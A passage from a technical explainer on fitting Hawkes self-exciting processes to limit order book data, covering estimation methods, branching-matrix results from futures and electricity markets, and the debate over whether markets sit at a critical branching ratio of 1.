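τ_k = ∫ λ_i(t) dt, taken from event k − 1 to event k.

If the model is right, these rescaled gaps are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. The rescaled stream then looks like a Poisson process, because the clock runs faster when the modeled event rate is higher. In the exponential example, if nothing else has happened recently, a gap of half a second after an event rescales to 0.57 and a gap of three seconds to 2.0. Neither is surprising, since about 14 percent of rescaled gaps should be longer than 2.

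The usual check is a quantile plot, which compares the sorted gaps with the values expected from an exponential distribution. Bacry and Muzy plot the last 3,000 gaps of each type, and a good fit lies along the diagonal. Too many short gaps mean that events cluster more than the fitted kernels predict. A plot of sorted values cannot show whether short gaps tend to follow short gaps, so this is worth checking separately. Coarse time stamps can spoil the test regardless of the kernel. Two of the Helsinki messages had the same millisecond time stamp as the message before them, which gives a gap of exactly zero, and such a gap has probability zero under an exponential distribution.

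A flexible kernel tends to pass the test on the data used to fit it, so the test is more informative on held-out data. Even then, passing shows only that the intensity is about right, not that events trigger one another.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods. Its data entries are the sample sizes at which the methods worked well in published simulations, and smaller samples may be enough for simple processes.

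| Method | Data | Computing cost | Shows inhibition? | Choices to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with exponential kernels | 16 events per matrix entry | One step per event in each pass | Not in the standard form | Number of decay rates |
| Expectation-maximisation | Can work with small samples if a penalty keeps the kernel smooth | All plausible parent-child pairs in each round | No | Ranges of delay, penalty |
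| Wiener-Hopf | 100,000 events per type | One pass over the data, then equations that become costly with many types | Yes, if the intensity rarely reaches zero | Bandwidth, time grid, longest delay |
| Binned autoregression | 5,000 events per type | One large regression | Yes, under the same condition | Bin width, longest delay |
| Cumulants | 100,000 events per type | Low, even for 100 types | Only the net effect | Range of delays to count |
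| Variance-to-mean | Thousands of windows | Negligible | Only the net effect | Window length |

Most of the evidence for these comparisons comes from the inventors of one of the methods. Kirchner expects the binned regression and the Wiener-Hopf method to give very similar kernels in most cases, since the Wiener-Hopf equations are the continuous-time version of a standard way to fit autoregressions. He suspects the regression is more reliable near a branching ratio of 1, but had not tested this in a large simulation.

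Kirchner suggests using the free-form estimates to decide which parametric kernels are plausible. If the estimated curve only falls, a sum of exponentials fitted by maximum likelihood is usually adequate, and its running totals take little computation to update with each new event. If the curve dips below zero or peaks after a delay, that model would miss the dip or delay, which is the most interesting part of the data.

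## What do fitted models show about limit order books?

In Hawkes models fitted to order books, most events raise the rate of further events of the same kind on the same side of the book, while price moves mainly trigger moves in the opposite direction. The most detailed evidence comes from three studies of futures on Eurex, a German exchange, in 2013 and 2014. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now.) The studies share an author, Emmanuel Bacry, and much of their data, so they do not independently confirm one another. Studies of an American futures market and a Dutch electricity market found some of the same patterns.

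### Reading a branching matrix

The American study has the simplest matrix. Kirchner applied the binned regression to E-mini S&P 500 futures, which track an index of large American companies. The model's two event types are trades and limit-order events, which include cancellations as well as new limit orders. The estimates below come from half an hour of trading on 6 September 2013, with about 20,000 trades and 40,000 limit-order events. Kirchner used bins of 0.01 seconds and ignored any influence beyond three seconds.

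| | Triggered by one trade | Triggered by one limit-order event |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| Limit-order events | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.54 ± 0.03 |

Each column has one source, and the margins are 95 percent confidence intervals. The 0.62 means that, in the fitted model, a trade directly triggers 0.62 further trades on average. The usual explanation is order splitting. Buying a thousand contracts at once would push the price up, so a program sends many small orders instead. Each small order predicts the next but doesn't cause it, because both come from the same earlier decision. Bacry and colleagues think that herding, in which traders follow one another, also contributes, but less.

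The 0.55 below it suggests that traders adjust the book after a trade. A trade uses up waiting offers, and other traders then refill the queue or move their own offers. These two reactions can't be told apart here because new limit orders and cancellations count as one type. The 0.54 in the second column probably reflects both order splitting and repositioning, where a trader cancels an offer and places it again at another price.

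Trades strongly excite limit-order events, but limit-order events hardly excite trades, as the 0.03 entry shows. The gap widens when indirect effects are included. Inverting I − G shows that the family started by a spontaneous trade averages about 2.9 trades and 3.5 limit-order events. The family started by a spontaneous limit-order event averages 2.4 limit-order events and only 0.2 trades.

Kirchner also averaged the estimates over 182 half-hour windows, with a cut-off of ten seconds. The first column became 0.64 and 0.75, and the second 0.02 and 0.59, so the asymmetry was not limited to one morning. But the exact entries depend on the cut-off, so a branching matrix is hard to interpret without knowing which cut-off was used.

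The kernels peak at 0.1 and 0.5 seconds and at whole seconds. A program that waits exactly half a second after a trade before sending an order would produce the peak at 0.5 seconds. Programs that act when the clock reaches a round time would also produce peaks, but Kirchner judged this effect too weak to explain the ones observed.

With bins of one millisecond, all four kernels are negative for the first two or three milliseconds, then peak at six milliseconds and again at ten. Taken literally, the negative values mean that each event briefly makes further events of both types less likely. Kirchner suspects a statistical artefact that compensates for some error in the model. The four curves are alike, which supports this suspicion, since trades and limit orders have no obvious reason to suppress themselves and each other in the same way. The data are also least reliable at these short delays,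 because the time stamps have a resolution of one millisecond and Kirchner kept only one event of each type per time stamp.

A time-rescaling test rejected the model for the half-hour window. The model's results were acceptable on stretches of 100 events, but small errors are harder to detect in samples that short. The matrix is a good summary of which event types tend to follow which, but it doesn't fully describe the stream.

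### Price moves and reaction times

The eight-type model of Bacry and colleagues separates the two sides of the book and adds price moves. Two of the types are upward and downward moves of the mid-price, whatever caused them. The other six are market orders, limit orders and cancellations that leave the price unchanged, counted separately at the best bid and the best ask. The researchers estimated all 64 kernels with their Wiener-Hopf method for slowly decaying kernels. Their data cover trading from June 2013 to June 2014 in futures on the DAX, a German share index, and on the Bund, a German government bond, and contain about 110 million DAX events and 123 million Bund events, with time stamps in microseconds.

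Market orders, limit orders and cancellations each mainly excite their own type on their own side. The kernels for this self-excitation decay roughly as a power law with an exponent slightly above 1. If the exponent were exactly 1, an event would have as many children between one and ten milliseconds later as between one and ten seconds later, but because it is slightly higher, each tenfold range of delays contributes slightly fewer than the one before. No single time scale dominates, so a single exponential fits badly.

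Other kernels are concentrated around a short delay. A buy market order that leaves the price unchanged raises the rate of upward price moves about 0.3 milliseconds later, and after that its direct effect is negligible. Bacry and colleagues interpret the delay as the average time that other traders need to react. Limit orders also affect the price, but more slowly. On the DAX, a new buy order at the best bid makes an upward move more likely, and a cancellation there has the opposite effect.

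Upward price moves mainly trigger downward ones, and the reverse. This offsets the tendency of buy orders to follow buy orders and sell orders to follow sell orders. Without it, traders could predict the next price rise from the last few orders.

The effect of a price move on later market orders depends on the tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. The Bund has a large tick relative to its usual spread. An upward move in its price excites sell market orders and inhibits buy market orders, because the new bid looks attractive to sellers and the new ask looks expensive to buyers. The DAX has a small tick, so each move changes the price less, and upward moves weakly excite buy market orders instead.

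The fitting procedure didn't require the two sides of the book to behave alike, but the estimates were nearly symmetric. Random errors in 64 separate kernels would be unlikely to produce this symmetry, so it is good evidence that the estimates are stable, though it is not evidence that the model is right.

### What moved the price?

Price moves are the strongest sources of excitation in the eight-type model, but that model doesn't distinguish moves caused by trades from moves caused by cancellations. Achab, Bacry and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of order book flows using a nonparametric estimation*, split the moves by cause, which gives twelve event types and a matrix of 144 entries. They estimated the matrix from 338 trading days between July 2013 and October 2014, using the cumulant method, which works without estimating the kernels. On the eight-type model, the cumulant method gave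 the same structure as the Wiener-Hopf method.

The most informative entries for the DAX appear below, with the mechanism that each suggests. The same entries exist with buying and selling swapped.

| Source | Event it triggers | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A market order uses up the best ask, and the price rises | A new sell limit order brings the price back down | Traders refill the gap |
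| A buy limit order inside the spread raises the price | A sell market order uses it up | A seller accepts the better price |
| A buy limit order inside the spread raises the price | A cancellation brings the price back down | A fast trader withdraws a short-lived offer |
| A cancellation removes the best ask, and the price rises | A new sell limit order brings the price back down | Another trader replaces the offer |
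| A market order, limit order or cancellation leaves the price unchanged | Another event of the same type on the same side | Order splitting and herding |
| A limit order leaves the price unchanged | A cancellation on either side | A trader moves an offer |

These mechanisms are interpretations, because the data contain no trader identities. Price-moving trades probably inhibit price-moving cancellations because an order that has already traded can't also be cancelled. The explanation based on fast traders' short-lived offers is more of a guess.

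Measured inhibition again depends on the length of the time window. Within one second, a market order that raises the price makes another such order less likely, because buyers now face a higher price. When Achab and colleagues counted over 500 seconds, most of this effect weakened or disappeared, because trades also tend to follow other trades, which outweighed the inhibition. A matrix entry near zero can therefore result from short-term inhibition and longer-term excitation cancelling out.

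The matrix hardly changed between morning, midday and late afternoon. Changes in the baseline rates accounted for most of the rise and fall in activity over the day, which supports the common practice of letting only the baseline vary with the time of day.

A result from Achab and colleagues seems to contradict Kirchner's. They calculated that only about 10 percent of market orders ultimately descend from another market order, and that most descend from a limit order or cancellation. The same calculation with Kirchner's matrix gives about half, given that limit-order events had roughly four times the baseline rate of trades. The difference is probably due to family length. The largest eigenvalue was 0.98 for the DAX with the 500-second window, against 0.72 for Kirchner's half hour with its three-second cut-off. When this eigenvalue is near 1, families last for many generations, so limit orders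 have many chances to trigger trades even if the matrix entry for that effect is small. Claims about an order's first ancestor are therefore much less robust than claims about its parent.

Achab and colleagues also fitted pairs of markets together, with eight event types for each market and so a matrix of 256 entries. One pair was the DAX and the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. The strongest links between the two markets were between price moves in the same direction, and the Euro Stoxx affected the DAX more than the DAX affected it. A DAX move also changed the flow of limit orders and cancellations on the Euro Stoxx. The difference arises because the Euro Stoxx has a coarser tick. A small DAX move is often too little to shift the Euro Stoxx price by a full tick, so traders there add or cancel limit orders instead. A Euro Stoxx price move is more informative because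 it is larger, and the DAX price follows.

The second pair, the Bund and the shorter-dated Bobl, showed a similar pattern, although both have large ticks. The more heavily traded Bund had the same role as the DAX in the first pair. In both pairs, effects were smaller between markets than within each market. News that reaches both markets at slightly different speeds could also produce the links between them.

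### Does the size of an order matter?

The models so far treat every order the same, whether it is for one contract or a thousand. The simplest way to include size is to attach it to each event as a number, called a mark, that scales the kernel. A trade of size v then adds f(v)φ(t) to the intensity, so large and small trades have effects of different heights but the same shape.

Rambaldi, Bacry and Lillo (2016), in *The role of volume in order book dynamics*, tested whether kernels for trades of different sizes have the same shape and differ only in height. They used DAX and Bund futures data from July 2013 to November 2014, sorted trades into six size groups, and treated each group as its own event type. They then estimated the 36 kernels without imposing a common shape. The shapes differed markedly, so a common shape with a variable height doesn't fit. Large trades had stronger and longer-lasting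 effects, which makes sense if other traders learn more from them.

Two peaks in these kernels help separate order splitting from reactions. Eurex advertised a round trip of 0.2 to 0.35 milliseconds for traders with computers next to its own, so nobody could respond to another trader's order much faster than 0.3 milliseconds. The peak at 0.1 milliseconds must therefore come from one trader sending several orders, or from several traders acting on the same signal. This peak was strongest between small trades of the same size, which fits order splitting. The peak at 0.3 milliseconds was more prominent when large trades were involved, which fits traders reacting to others' orders. The argument is unusually strong for this field because it rests on a physical limit rather than on assumptions about traders' motives.

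A type of event's contribution to the total effect depends on both the size of each event's effect and how common such events are. On the DAX, each trade of more than ten contracts had a large effect, but these made up only 1.7 percent of all trades. Single-contract trades made up 64.5 percent of all trades and accounted for the largest share of triggered trades.

Rambaldi and colleagues then extended the model to market orders, limit orders and cancellations on both sides, each split into four sizes, which gives 24 event types and 576 kernels. Limit orders and cancellations on the same side excited each other mainly when their sizes matched, as expected if traders cancel an order and place the same quantity elsewhere. Large orders were also more often spontaneous. On the DAX, about 72 percent of limit orders for more than ten contracts came from the baseline, compared with 20 percent of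 those for one contract. Both figures are probably too high, since the estimated kernels stop after half a second.

Evidence that order size affects the timing of later orders is mixed. In *Limit Order Book Dynamics and Order Size Modelling Using Compound Hawkes*, Jain, Kochems and colleagues (2023) found what they call weak evidence that past sizes do not affect arrival rates for Apple shares on Nasdaq. More than 60 percent of limit orders in their sample were for exactly 100 shares, so size may carry less information there. The Eurex result, that size does affect timing, is based on many separately estimated kernels and is the stronger of the two, but it covers only two contracts.

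### The missing state of the book

All these models predict events from past events alone. The plain model therefore gives two books with the same recent history the same intensities, even if one has a spread of one tick and the other a spread of ten. Yet a wide spread encourages new offers inside it, while a one-tick spread has no room for them. The model can even generate a cancellation from an empty queue. Bacry and colleagues say the main thing their model lacks is probably this dependence on the current state of the book.

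*Limit Order Book Simulations* describes the opposite extreme, queue-reactive models, in which the rate of each event depends on the current queue lengths and not on earlier events. Bacry and colleagues expect the true intensities to depend on both.

The plain model also omits price history. It adds up separate effects, so it has no term for a run of price moves in one direction. *Non-parametric Estimation of Quadratic Hawkes Processes for Order Book Events* adds terms for pairs of past price changes. When the extended model is fitted to data, these terms reduce to two main effects, one of recent volatility and one of recent trends. The effect of trends also fades as a power law.

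A state-dependent Hawkes model keeps the memory of events but lets the parameters vary with the condition of the book:

λ_i(t) = μ_i^x + Σ_j Σ_s φ_ij^x(t − s),

where x is the state just before time t. Each state has its own baseline rates and kernels, and therefore its own branching matrix. An earlier version by Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen defined the states by the spread or by the imbalance between the two queues, and kept the baseline the same in every state.

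*Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes* (Jhabli, AlSkaif and colleagues, 2026) applies state-dependent Hawkes processes to the Dutch intraday electricity market. Traders there buy and sell power for a given hour until shortly before delivery, as forecasts of wind and sun improve. The study covers 2,161 hourly contracts from January to March 2024 and about 24.6 million events in the last four hours of trading. The events are new buy orders, new sell orders, buy trades and sell trades.

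The state comes from a stress index that averages the spread, the volume in the book and recent price volatility, each measured against its usual level for that contract. The lowest third of the index counts as low stress and the highest third as high stress. Each fitted kernel is a single exponential. The table shows averages over all contracts.

| | Low stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|
| Buy trades triggered by one buy trade | 0.40 | 0.46 |
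| Sell trades triggered by one sell trade | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous buy orders per 1,000 seconds | 20.0 | 36.6 |
| Spontaneous sell orders per 1,000 seconds | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| Spontaneous buy trades per 1,000 seconds | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Spontaneous sell trades per 1,000 seconds | 4.3 | 6.1 |

Trades trigger more trades under stress, but the branching ratio does not rise. It is slightly higher in the middle state, at 0.922. The baseline rate changes more, roughly doubling for orders. So a stressed market is busier mostly because there are more events that the model does not attribute to earlier ones, not because each event sets off a longer chain.

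Jhabli and colleagues found the same asymmetry as Kirchner. On average, one trade triggered between 0.26 and 0.39 new orders on its own side, while one order triggered at most 0.05 trades. Buying and selling barely excited each other. (Their printed matrices list the triggering event in the rows, the reverse of the layout above.)

The rise from 0.40 to 0.46 is less certain than the asymmetry, because it comes from the model's fit to trades, which is its worst. A test of the rescaled gaps accepted the model for orders in 72 to 81 percent of contracts, but for trades in fewer than 10 percent. Under high stress, a typical contract had about 200 trades of each type, or roughly four for each parameter estimated from them. Stress also tends to build as the end of trading approaches, so some of the difference between states may be due to the time remaining.

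Including the state improved the fit. Tests found no leftover correlation between successive gaps in about 43 percent of cases for the model with three states, compared with only 14 percent for the model without the state. Different definitions of stress gave broadly similar results. The index uses averages over the whole contract, so it can't be computed live in this form.

### Simulators

A fitted model can also simulate a market. The simulator draws the time and type of the next event from the intensities, assigns the event a size, updates the book and the intensities, and repeats. Traders want such simulators because there is only one historical record, and a strategy tuned to it may fail in future markets.

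Researchers usually test a fitted model by checking whether its simulated market has the statistical regularities of real ones. *Limit Order Book Simulations* lists many of these regularities, including the distribution of returns, the average shape of the book and the clustering of volatile periods. Hawkes simulators reproduce this volatility clustering and, unlike Poisson simulators, the clustering of orders. With several assets, they can also reproduce the Epps effect, in which the correlation between two prices is weaker when measured over shorter intervals.

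Other regularities require additions to the model. The simulator of Jain and Kochems, which has twelve event types for Apple shares, makes three. It multiplies the intensities by a factor for each half hour, since trading is heaviest near the open and the close. It sets any negative intensity to zero, so that events can inhibit one another. It also multiplies the rate of limit orders inside the spread by (s − 1)^β, where s is the spread in ticks and β is positive. This factor is zero when the spread is one tick, so no order can arrive inside the spread when there is no free price there.

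Their simulator also reproduces concave market impact, meaning that doubling the size of a purchase less than doubles its effect on the price. But it draws order sizes independently of market conditions, and the length of a queue has no effect on the rate of new orders. When a price move exposes a deeper level of the book, the simulator draws the volume there at random. Jain and Kochems call the assumption about order sizes quite strong and leave reactions to queue length for later work.

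In the electricity study, real trades came in tighter bursts, with longer gaps between them, than the fitted model predicts. A simulator with those parameters would space its trades too evenly, though its orders would look fairly realistic.

When a new strategy is tested in a Hawkes simulator, the simulator is likely to exaggerate how much trading follows the strategy's market orders. It raises the rate of further market orders after each one, just as it would after any other market order. But in the real data, many of the orders that followed a market order came from the same trader splitting a large purchase. A single order from the strategy is not part of such a split, so those further orders would not follow it.

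## How much market activity triggers itself, and why do estimates disagree?

The order-book models above gave very different answers, from 0.72 for Kirchner's half hour of S&P trading to 0.98 for the DAX. Most of the dispute concerns a simpler model, in which the only event is a change in the mid-price of the E-mini S&P 500 future. Researchers at ETH Zurich estimated that the ratio was well below 1 but rose over the years, while researchers at Capital Fund Management, an investment firm in Paris, estimated that it was about 1 throughout. The question interests economists because prices move more than news seems to justify, and a high ratio might explain why. But a "spontaneous" event in this model is only one that earlier price changes did not predict, so it need not be a reaction to news.

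### A rising ratio

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, studied 24 million mid-price changes between January 1998 and August 2010. They fitted a Hawkes model with a constant baseline and a single exponential kernel to each window of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, then averaged the results over two-month periods. The branching ratio, which estimates the share of price changes triggered by earlier ones, was about 0.3 until mid-2000, 0.6 by late 2002, and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onwards. They concluded that more than 70 percent of recent price changes were reactions to earlier ones, and they linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading. They also proposed the ratio as an early sign of flash crashes, which are sudden steep falls in price that largely reverse within minutes.

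To check whether the ratio only reflected how busy the market was, they kept the number of price changes in each day but randomized their times. The estimates from the randomized data were far below those from the real data, which rules out the number of events as the explanation. But randomizing the times also removed any changes in the baseline during the day, so the test cannot distinguish triggering from a changing baseline.

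A constant baseline is more plausible over half an hour than over a day. But a fit to a short window treats an event as spontaneous if the event that triggered it came before the window began, so Filimonov and Sornette said that their estimates were probably too low.

### A ratio of 1 throughout

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) fitted a power-law kernel to the same contract, using two months of trading hours at a time and correcting for the average daily pattern of activity. The ratio stayed close to 1, the critical value, from 1998 to 2011, while the shortest delay at which events triggered others fell roughly as fast as computers sped up.

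This speeding-up could explain the rise in the earlier estimates. Hardiman and colleagues' kernel decays as 1/t^1.15 beyond a shortest delay τ₀, so the share of its area beyond a time T is (τ₀/T)^0.15. About 67 percent of the area lies within 30 minutes if τ₀ is one second, rising to 84 percent if τ₀ is a hundredth of a second. An estimate limited to 30 minutes would therefore show more self-excitation in the faster market, even though the total is the same. Hardiman and colleagues tested this by simulating processes with a ratio of exactly 1 and the shortest delays they had estimated for each period. They then fitted exponential kernels to 30-minute windows and got estimates that were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published ones.

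They also had a theoretical argument for n = 1. If Λ is the mean event rate, the covariance of the rate with itself, summed over all delays, equals Λ/(1 − n)², which is finite for any n below 1. But in the market data, the correlations fade so slowly over days and weeks that the sum seems to be infinite. The only stationary Hawkes process with that property has n = 1.

If the branching ratio n is exactly 1, the mean rate μ/(1 − n) can stay finite only if the baseline μ is zero. Every price change would then be triggered by an earlier one, with no first event. Such a process is mathematically possible, but Hardiman and colleagues suggest that a ratio just below 1 may describe markets better.

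The two groups agree that self-excitation within half an hour increased, but disagree about whether slower changes in activity are also self-excitation. Bacry and colleagues accepted in their 2015 review that the exponential kernel had biased the first estimates, because market kernels decay slowly, but this does not settle whether the higher estimates are right.

### What pushes estimates towards 1

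Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* with simulations in which they knew the true ratio. The table gives some of the results.

| Simulated data | True ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two stretches with baselines 40 percent apart | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Poisson events at a different rate each day, taken from the real market | 0 | About 1 |
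| Seven Poisson events a second, with badly rounded time stamps | 0 | 0.86 |
| One percent of gaps replaced by extremely long ones | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| A power-law kernel fitted with a slightly different one | About 0.8 | About 1 |

The top two rows most weaken the claim of a ratio near 1. Suppose the price changes 10,000 times on Monday and 30,000 times on Tuesday, and no change triggers another. A constant baseline alone cannot fit both days. A low baseline with a long kernel fits better, because on Tuesday many recent events do predict many further events. The estimated ratio therefore rises, even though only the baseline changed.

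Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the average daily pattern of trading, but the number of price changes per day varied by a factor of two to five within two months. Single announcements can also cause sudden bursts of trading. On 18 September 2007, the US Federal Reserve set its interest rate at 4.75 percent when investors expected 5 percent, and trading jumped almost at once. An average daily pattern doesn't explain most of that jump, so it adds to the estimated self-excitation.

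Filimonov and Sornette also simulated a process with a true ratio of 0.3, a memory of ten seconds and a baseline that followed the real market's daily activity. The estimated ratio was often above 1, and the fitted power law resembled the one Hardiman and colleagues had found. The time-rescaling test did not detect the error. A good fit over two months is therefore weak evidence for a ratio near 1.

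The rounding problem comes from how exchanges send data. In 2002 the exchange bundled its updates into packages about a second apart, and the data provider added millisecond time stamps only after the packages arrived. Hardiman and colleagues treated these stamps as accurate and scattered simultaneous events within one millisecond. If each package holds seven unrelated events, the stream looks like a series of bursts. In a Hawkes fit, each burst counts as a family of seven. Families have 1/(1 − n) members on average, so setting this equal to seven gives n = 1 − 1/7, or about 0.857, close to the simulation's result of 0.856.

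This effect was probably smaller in the real data, because the provider's processing delays partly spread the events out again. It also cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimates of Hardiman and colleagues stayed near 1 until the end of 2011, even though the time stamps became much more accurate in the second half of 2009.

Long silences are a particular problem for power-law kernels. A high baseline rate makes a long silence very unlikely, so such silences tend to lower the fitted baseline. The event that ends the silence must then be explained by earlier events. A power-law kernel can attribute it to events long before, but an exponential kernel has decayed to almost nothing by then. In the simulations, the exponential estimate barely changed.

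Real price changes have longer gaps between them than a fitted Hawkes process produces. The longest real gap was more than ten times the 99th percentile, compared with about three times in simulations. But the simulated test was more extreme than the real data. It made one percent of gaps twice as long as the longest original gap, while fewer than 0.4 percent of real gaps exceeded even twice the 99th percentile. The 0.98 in the table is therefore a poor guide to the size of this bias in practice.

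The last row concerns the kernel at very short delays. Hardiman and colleagues used a curve that starts at zero, since nobody can react instantly, then rises to a peak and decays. Filimonov and Sornette fitted this curve to events simulated from a power law that is highest at zero delay, and the estimated ratio was too high by 0.2 or more for most true ratios. This is probably because the fitted curve needs a flatter slope to match the short delays, which adds area to its tail. Fitting the power law to events simulated from the peaked curve lowered the estimate by at most 0.07.

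One of their objections seems to be wrong. For March and April 2001, they found that the likelihood had two peaks, the higher at a ratio of 0.08 and the lower at 1.11, which is close to the published estimate. They argued that Hardiman and colleagues had stopped at the wrong peak. Hardiman and Bouchaud answered that the higher peak mostly describes the artificial bursts within a millisecond, and the parameters support their answer. The kernel at that peak has a time scale of 0.28 milliseconds, far shorter than the accuracy of the time stamps, so it fits the rounding error and cannot describe how people or programs traded in 2001.

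Hardiman and Bouchaud then applied their variance-to-mean estimator, which doesn't require choosing a kernel. With a fixed counting window of 30 seconds, the ratio rose over the years, as in the first study. When they halved the window every 18 months to match the market's increasing speed, the ratio stayed constant, and with longer windows it approached 1. This method avoids the objections about kernel shape and multiple peaks, but not the one about the baseline, because it counts all extra variance as self-excitation. Hardiman and Bouchaud acknowledge this assumption, and add that the ratio of 1 holds only if a Hawkes process describes the market exactly and that the real dynamics may well be nonlinear.

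### Letting the baseline vary

A more direct approach is to estimate a changing baseline together with the kernel. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) did this with expectation-maximisation in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, and chose how flexible the baseline should be with a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. They strongly rejected a ratio of 1, both for single event streams and for pairs.

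In *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates* (2020), the same three researchers, Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley, then examined how the length of the window affects the estimate, using price changes in the S&P future and the euro-dollar exchange rate. With a flexible baseline, the estimate depended little on the window's length and was usually far from 1. A constant baseline caused only a small error for windows of up to two hours, but an error of up to 0.3 for windows of several days, which could make a ratio of 0.7 look like 1. They also rejected criticality in event counts covering months.

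Lallouache and Challet (2014) provide independent evidence from trades in euros and dollars in *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*. For whole days, a power-law kernel gave a ratio of 0.92 with a constant baseline and 0.81 with one that could change during the day. With the changing baseline, the ratio also varied by kernel, from 0.48 for a single exponential to 0.83 for three exponentials and 0.98 for a longer-range power law. The kernels with the highest ratios never fitted best.

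A flexible baseline can cause the opposite error. If it follows every rise and fall in activity, it also accounts for the triggered events, and the ratio falls towards zero. Penalizing extra parameters limits this, but it cannot remove the ambiguity between triggering and a rate that varies for outside reasons, which Hawkes pointed out in 1971.

On this evidence, a ratio of about 0.6 to 0.8 is a reasonable estimate for these two markets within a day. The evidence does not establish that markets are always critical. Supporting claims about self-excitation over days or weeks requires information beyond the event times, such as records of news or of who placed each order.

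*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) returns to the idea of critical markets and cites Hardiman and colleagues. A changing baseline may also have raised the eigenvalues of about 0.9 in the Dutch electricity study, which let the baseline differ only between levels of market stress.

### How much data can one model fit?

A fitted ratio means little if the model fits the data poorly. Lallouache and Challet tested the fit on three months of currency trades from early 2012 by checking whether the rescaled gaps between trades followed an exponential distribution, had the right variance and were uncorrelated. The table shows average p-values. A p-value is the probability that data from a correct model would deviate at least as much as the observed data, and values below 0.05 usually count as a rejection of the model.

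| | One hour, two exponentials | One day, three exponentials | Two days, three exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Correlation | 0.38 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| Branching ratio | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model fits an hour of data easily but only barely fits a full day. Over two days, no kernel passed all three tests on average, and the kernel with three exponentials passed them all for only one of the 26 pairs of days. Lallouache and Challet attribute this to changes in both the baseline and the self-excitation. The mix of traders varies by hour and by day, for example when human traders go to lunch while trading programs keep running.

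Sample size explains part of the pattern. At the 5 percent level, the distribution test allows a maximum deviation of about 1.36 divided by the square root of the number of events. That is 0.035 for the 1,500 trades of a busy hour, 0.011 for the 15,000 of a day and 0.008 for two days. The same imperfect model can therefore pass on an hour of data and fail on a day. Hardiman and colleagues reported a deviation of 0.031 for two months of 2009, which would pass in a sample of 1,500 events but not with the hundreds of thousands of price changes in that period.

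The passes also depend on how Lallouache and Challet prepared the data. The records came in slices of a tenth of a second, and about 8 percent of the slices with trades did not show how many trades had occurred. They tried several rules for filling in the missing counts and kept the one that produced the best test results. The choice of rule hardly changed the ratios but did affect the p-values.

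Filimonov and Sornette rejected their model of S&P price changes in 0.12 percent of 10-minute windows, 1.6 percent of 20-minute windows, 13 percent of 30-minute windows and more than half of one-hour windows. The time stamps were in whole seconds, so they scattered the events within each second in 50 different ways. They rejected a window only if all 50 versions failed, which is a lenient rule. The single exponential kernel may have contributed to the rejections as much as the constant baseline did, since it also performed badly on an hour of currency trades.

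The same problem arises in models with several event types. Martins and Hendricks (2016), in *The Statistical Significance of Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, fitted models to four types of event from the Johannesburg Stock Exchange: trades that use up the best bid or ask, and new bids or asks inside the spread. They let the baseline vary over the day and compared kernels with one, two and three exponentials. Each added exponential improved the fit in their tests.

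### Did the ratio warn of the 2010 flash crash?

Filimonov and Sornette's case for an early warning rests on a comparison of two days in 2010. On 27 April, the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Greece and Portugal, and US share prices fell sharply. On 6 May, a large sell order in S&P futures set off a burst of algorithmic trading, and the fall spread to other markets. The price drops and trading volumes were similar on both days, but the branching ratio stayed within its usual range on 27 April, while on 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 and reached 0.95 at 14:45, the peak of the crash.

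The estimate at the peak may be too high. The mid-price was changing up to 194 times a second, and a constant baseline cannot follow such a steep rise in activity within a ten-minute window. The simulations with shifting baselines show that this kind of error raises the estimate. Hardiman and Bouchaud found a similar peak with their variance method, but that method has the same weakness.

The stronger evidence for a warning comes from 14:30, 15 minutes earlier. Trading had been speeding up at a similar pace on both days until then, but on 6 May the ratio was already above its 95 percent quantile, a difference that faster trading alone does not explain. However, by definition, one reading in twenty exceeds a 95 percent quantile under normal conditions. A new estimate every five minutes gives about 80 readings per trading day, so an alarm set at this level would produce about four false alarms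 a day.

Showing that the ratio gives useful warnings would require fixing a threshold in advance, applying it to years of data, and counting the false alarms and missed crashes. Filimonov and Sornette had nearly 200,000 ten-minute estimates, enough to count false alarms. But they reported only these two days of crashes, which they chose because they knew what had happened. In 2013, Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement on whether the ratio could warn of crashes.

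*Classification of flash crashes using the Hawkes(p,q) framework* (Wehrli and Sornette, 2022) studied flash crashes in shares, bonds, currencies and cryptocurrencies, using a model in which both the baseline and the self-excitation can change over time. It found no universal pattern around the crashes. Wehrli and Sornette recommend the method for analysing crashes afterwards, and describe short-term forecasting only as a possibility for crashes that arise from self-excitation. So far, the branching ratio has helped describe crashes after the fact, but nobody in this dispute has shown that it predicts them. Even a reliable estimate of the ratio would have given no warning on 27 April, when the cause was news from outside the market.

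## Does AI-driven trading produce the self-excitation?

AI is not necessary for strong self-excitation in order books, which appears in data from before deep learning became practical, around 2012. For S&P futures, Filimonov and Sornette estimated that the branching ratio had reached 0.7 by 2007, and Hardiman and colleagues estimated that it was already close to 1 in 1998. Programs must produce at least the fastest part of the self-excitation, because people cannot react within a millisecond, but a program that sends another small order every half second needs no AI. It is harder to say whether AI has added to the self-excitation since 2012, and all the evidence is indirect.

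### What AI does in trading

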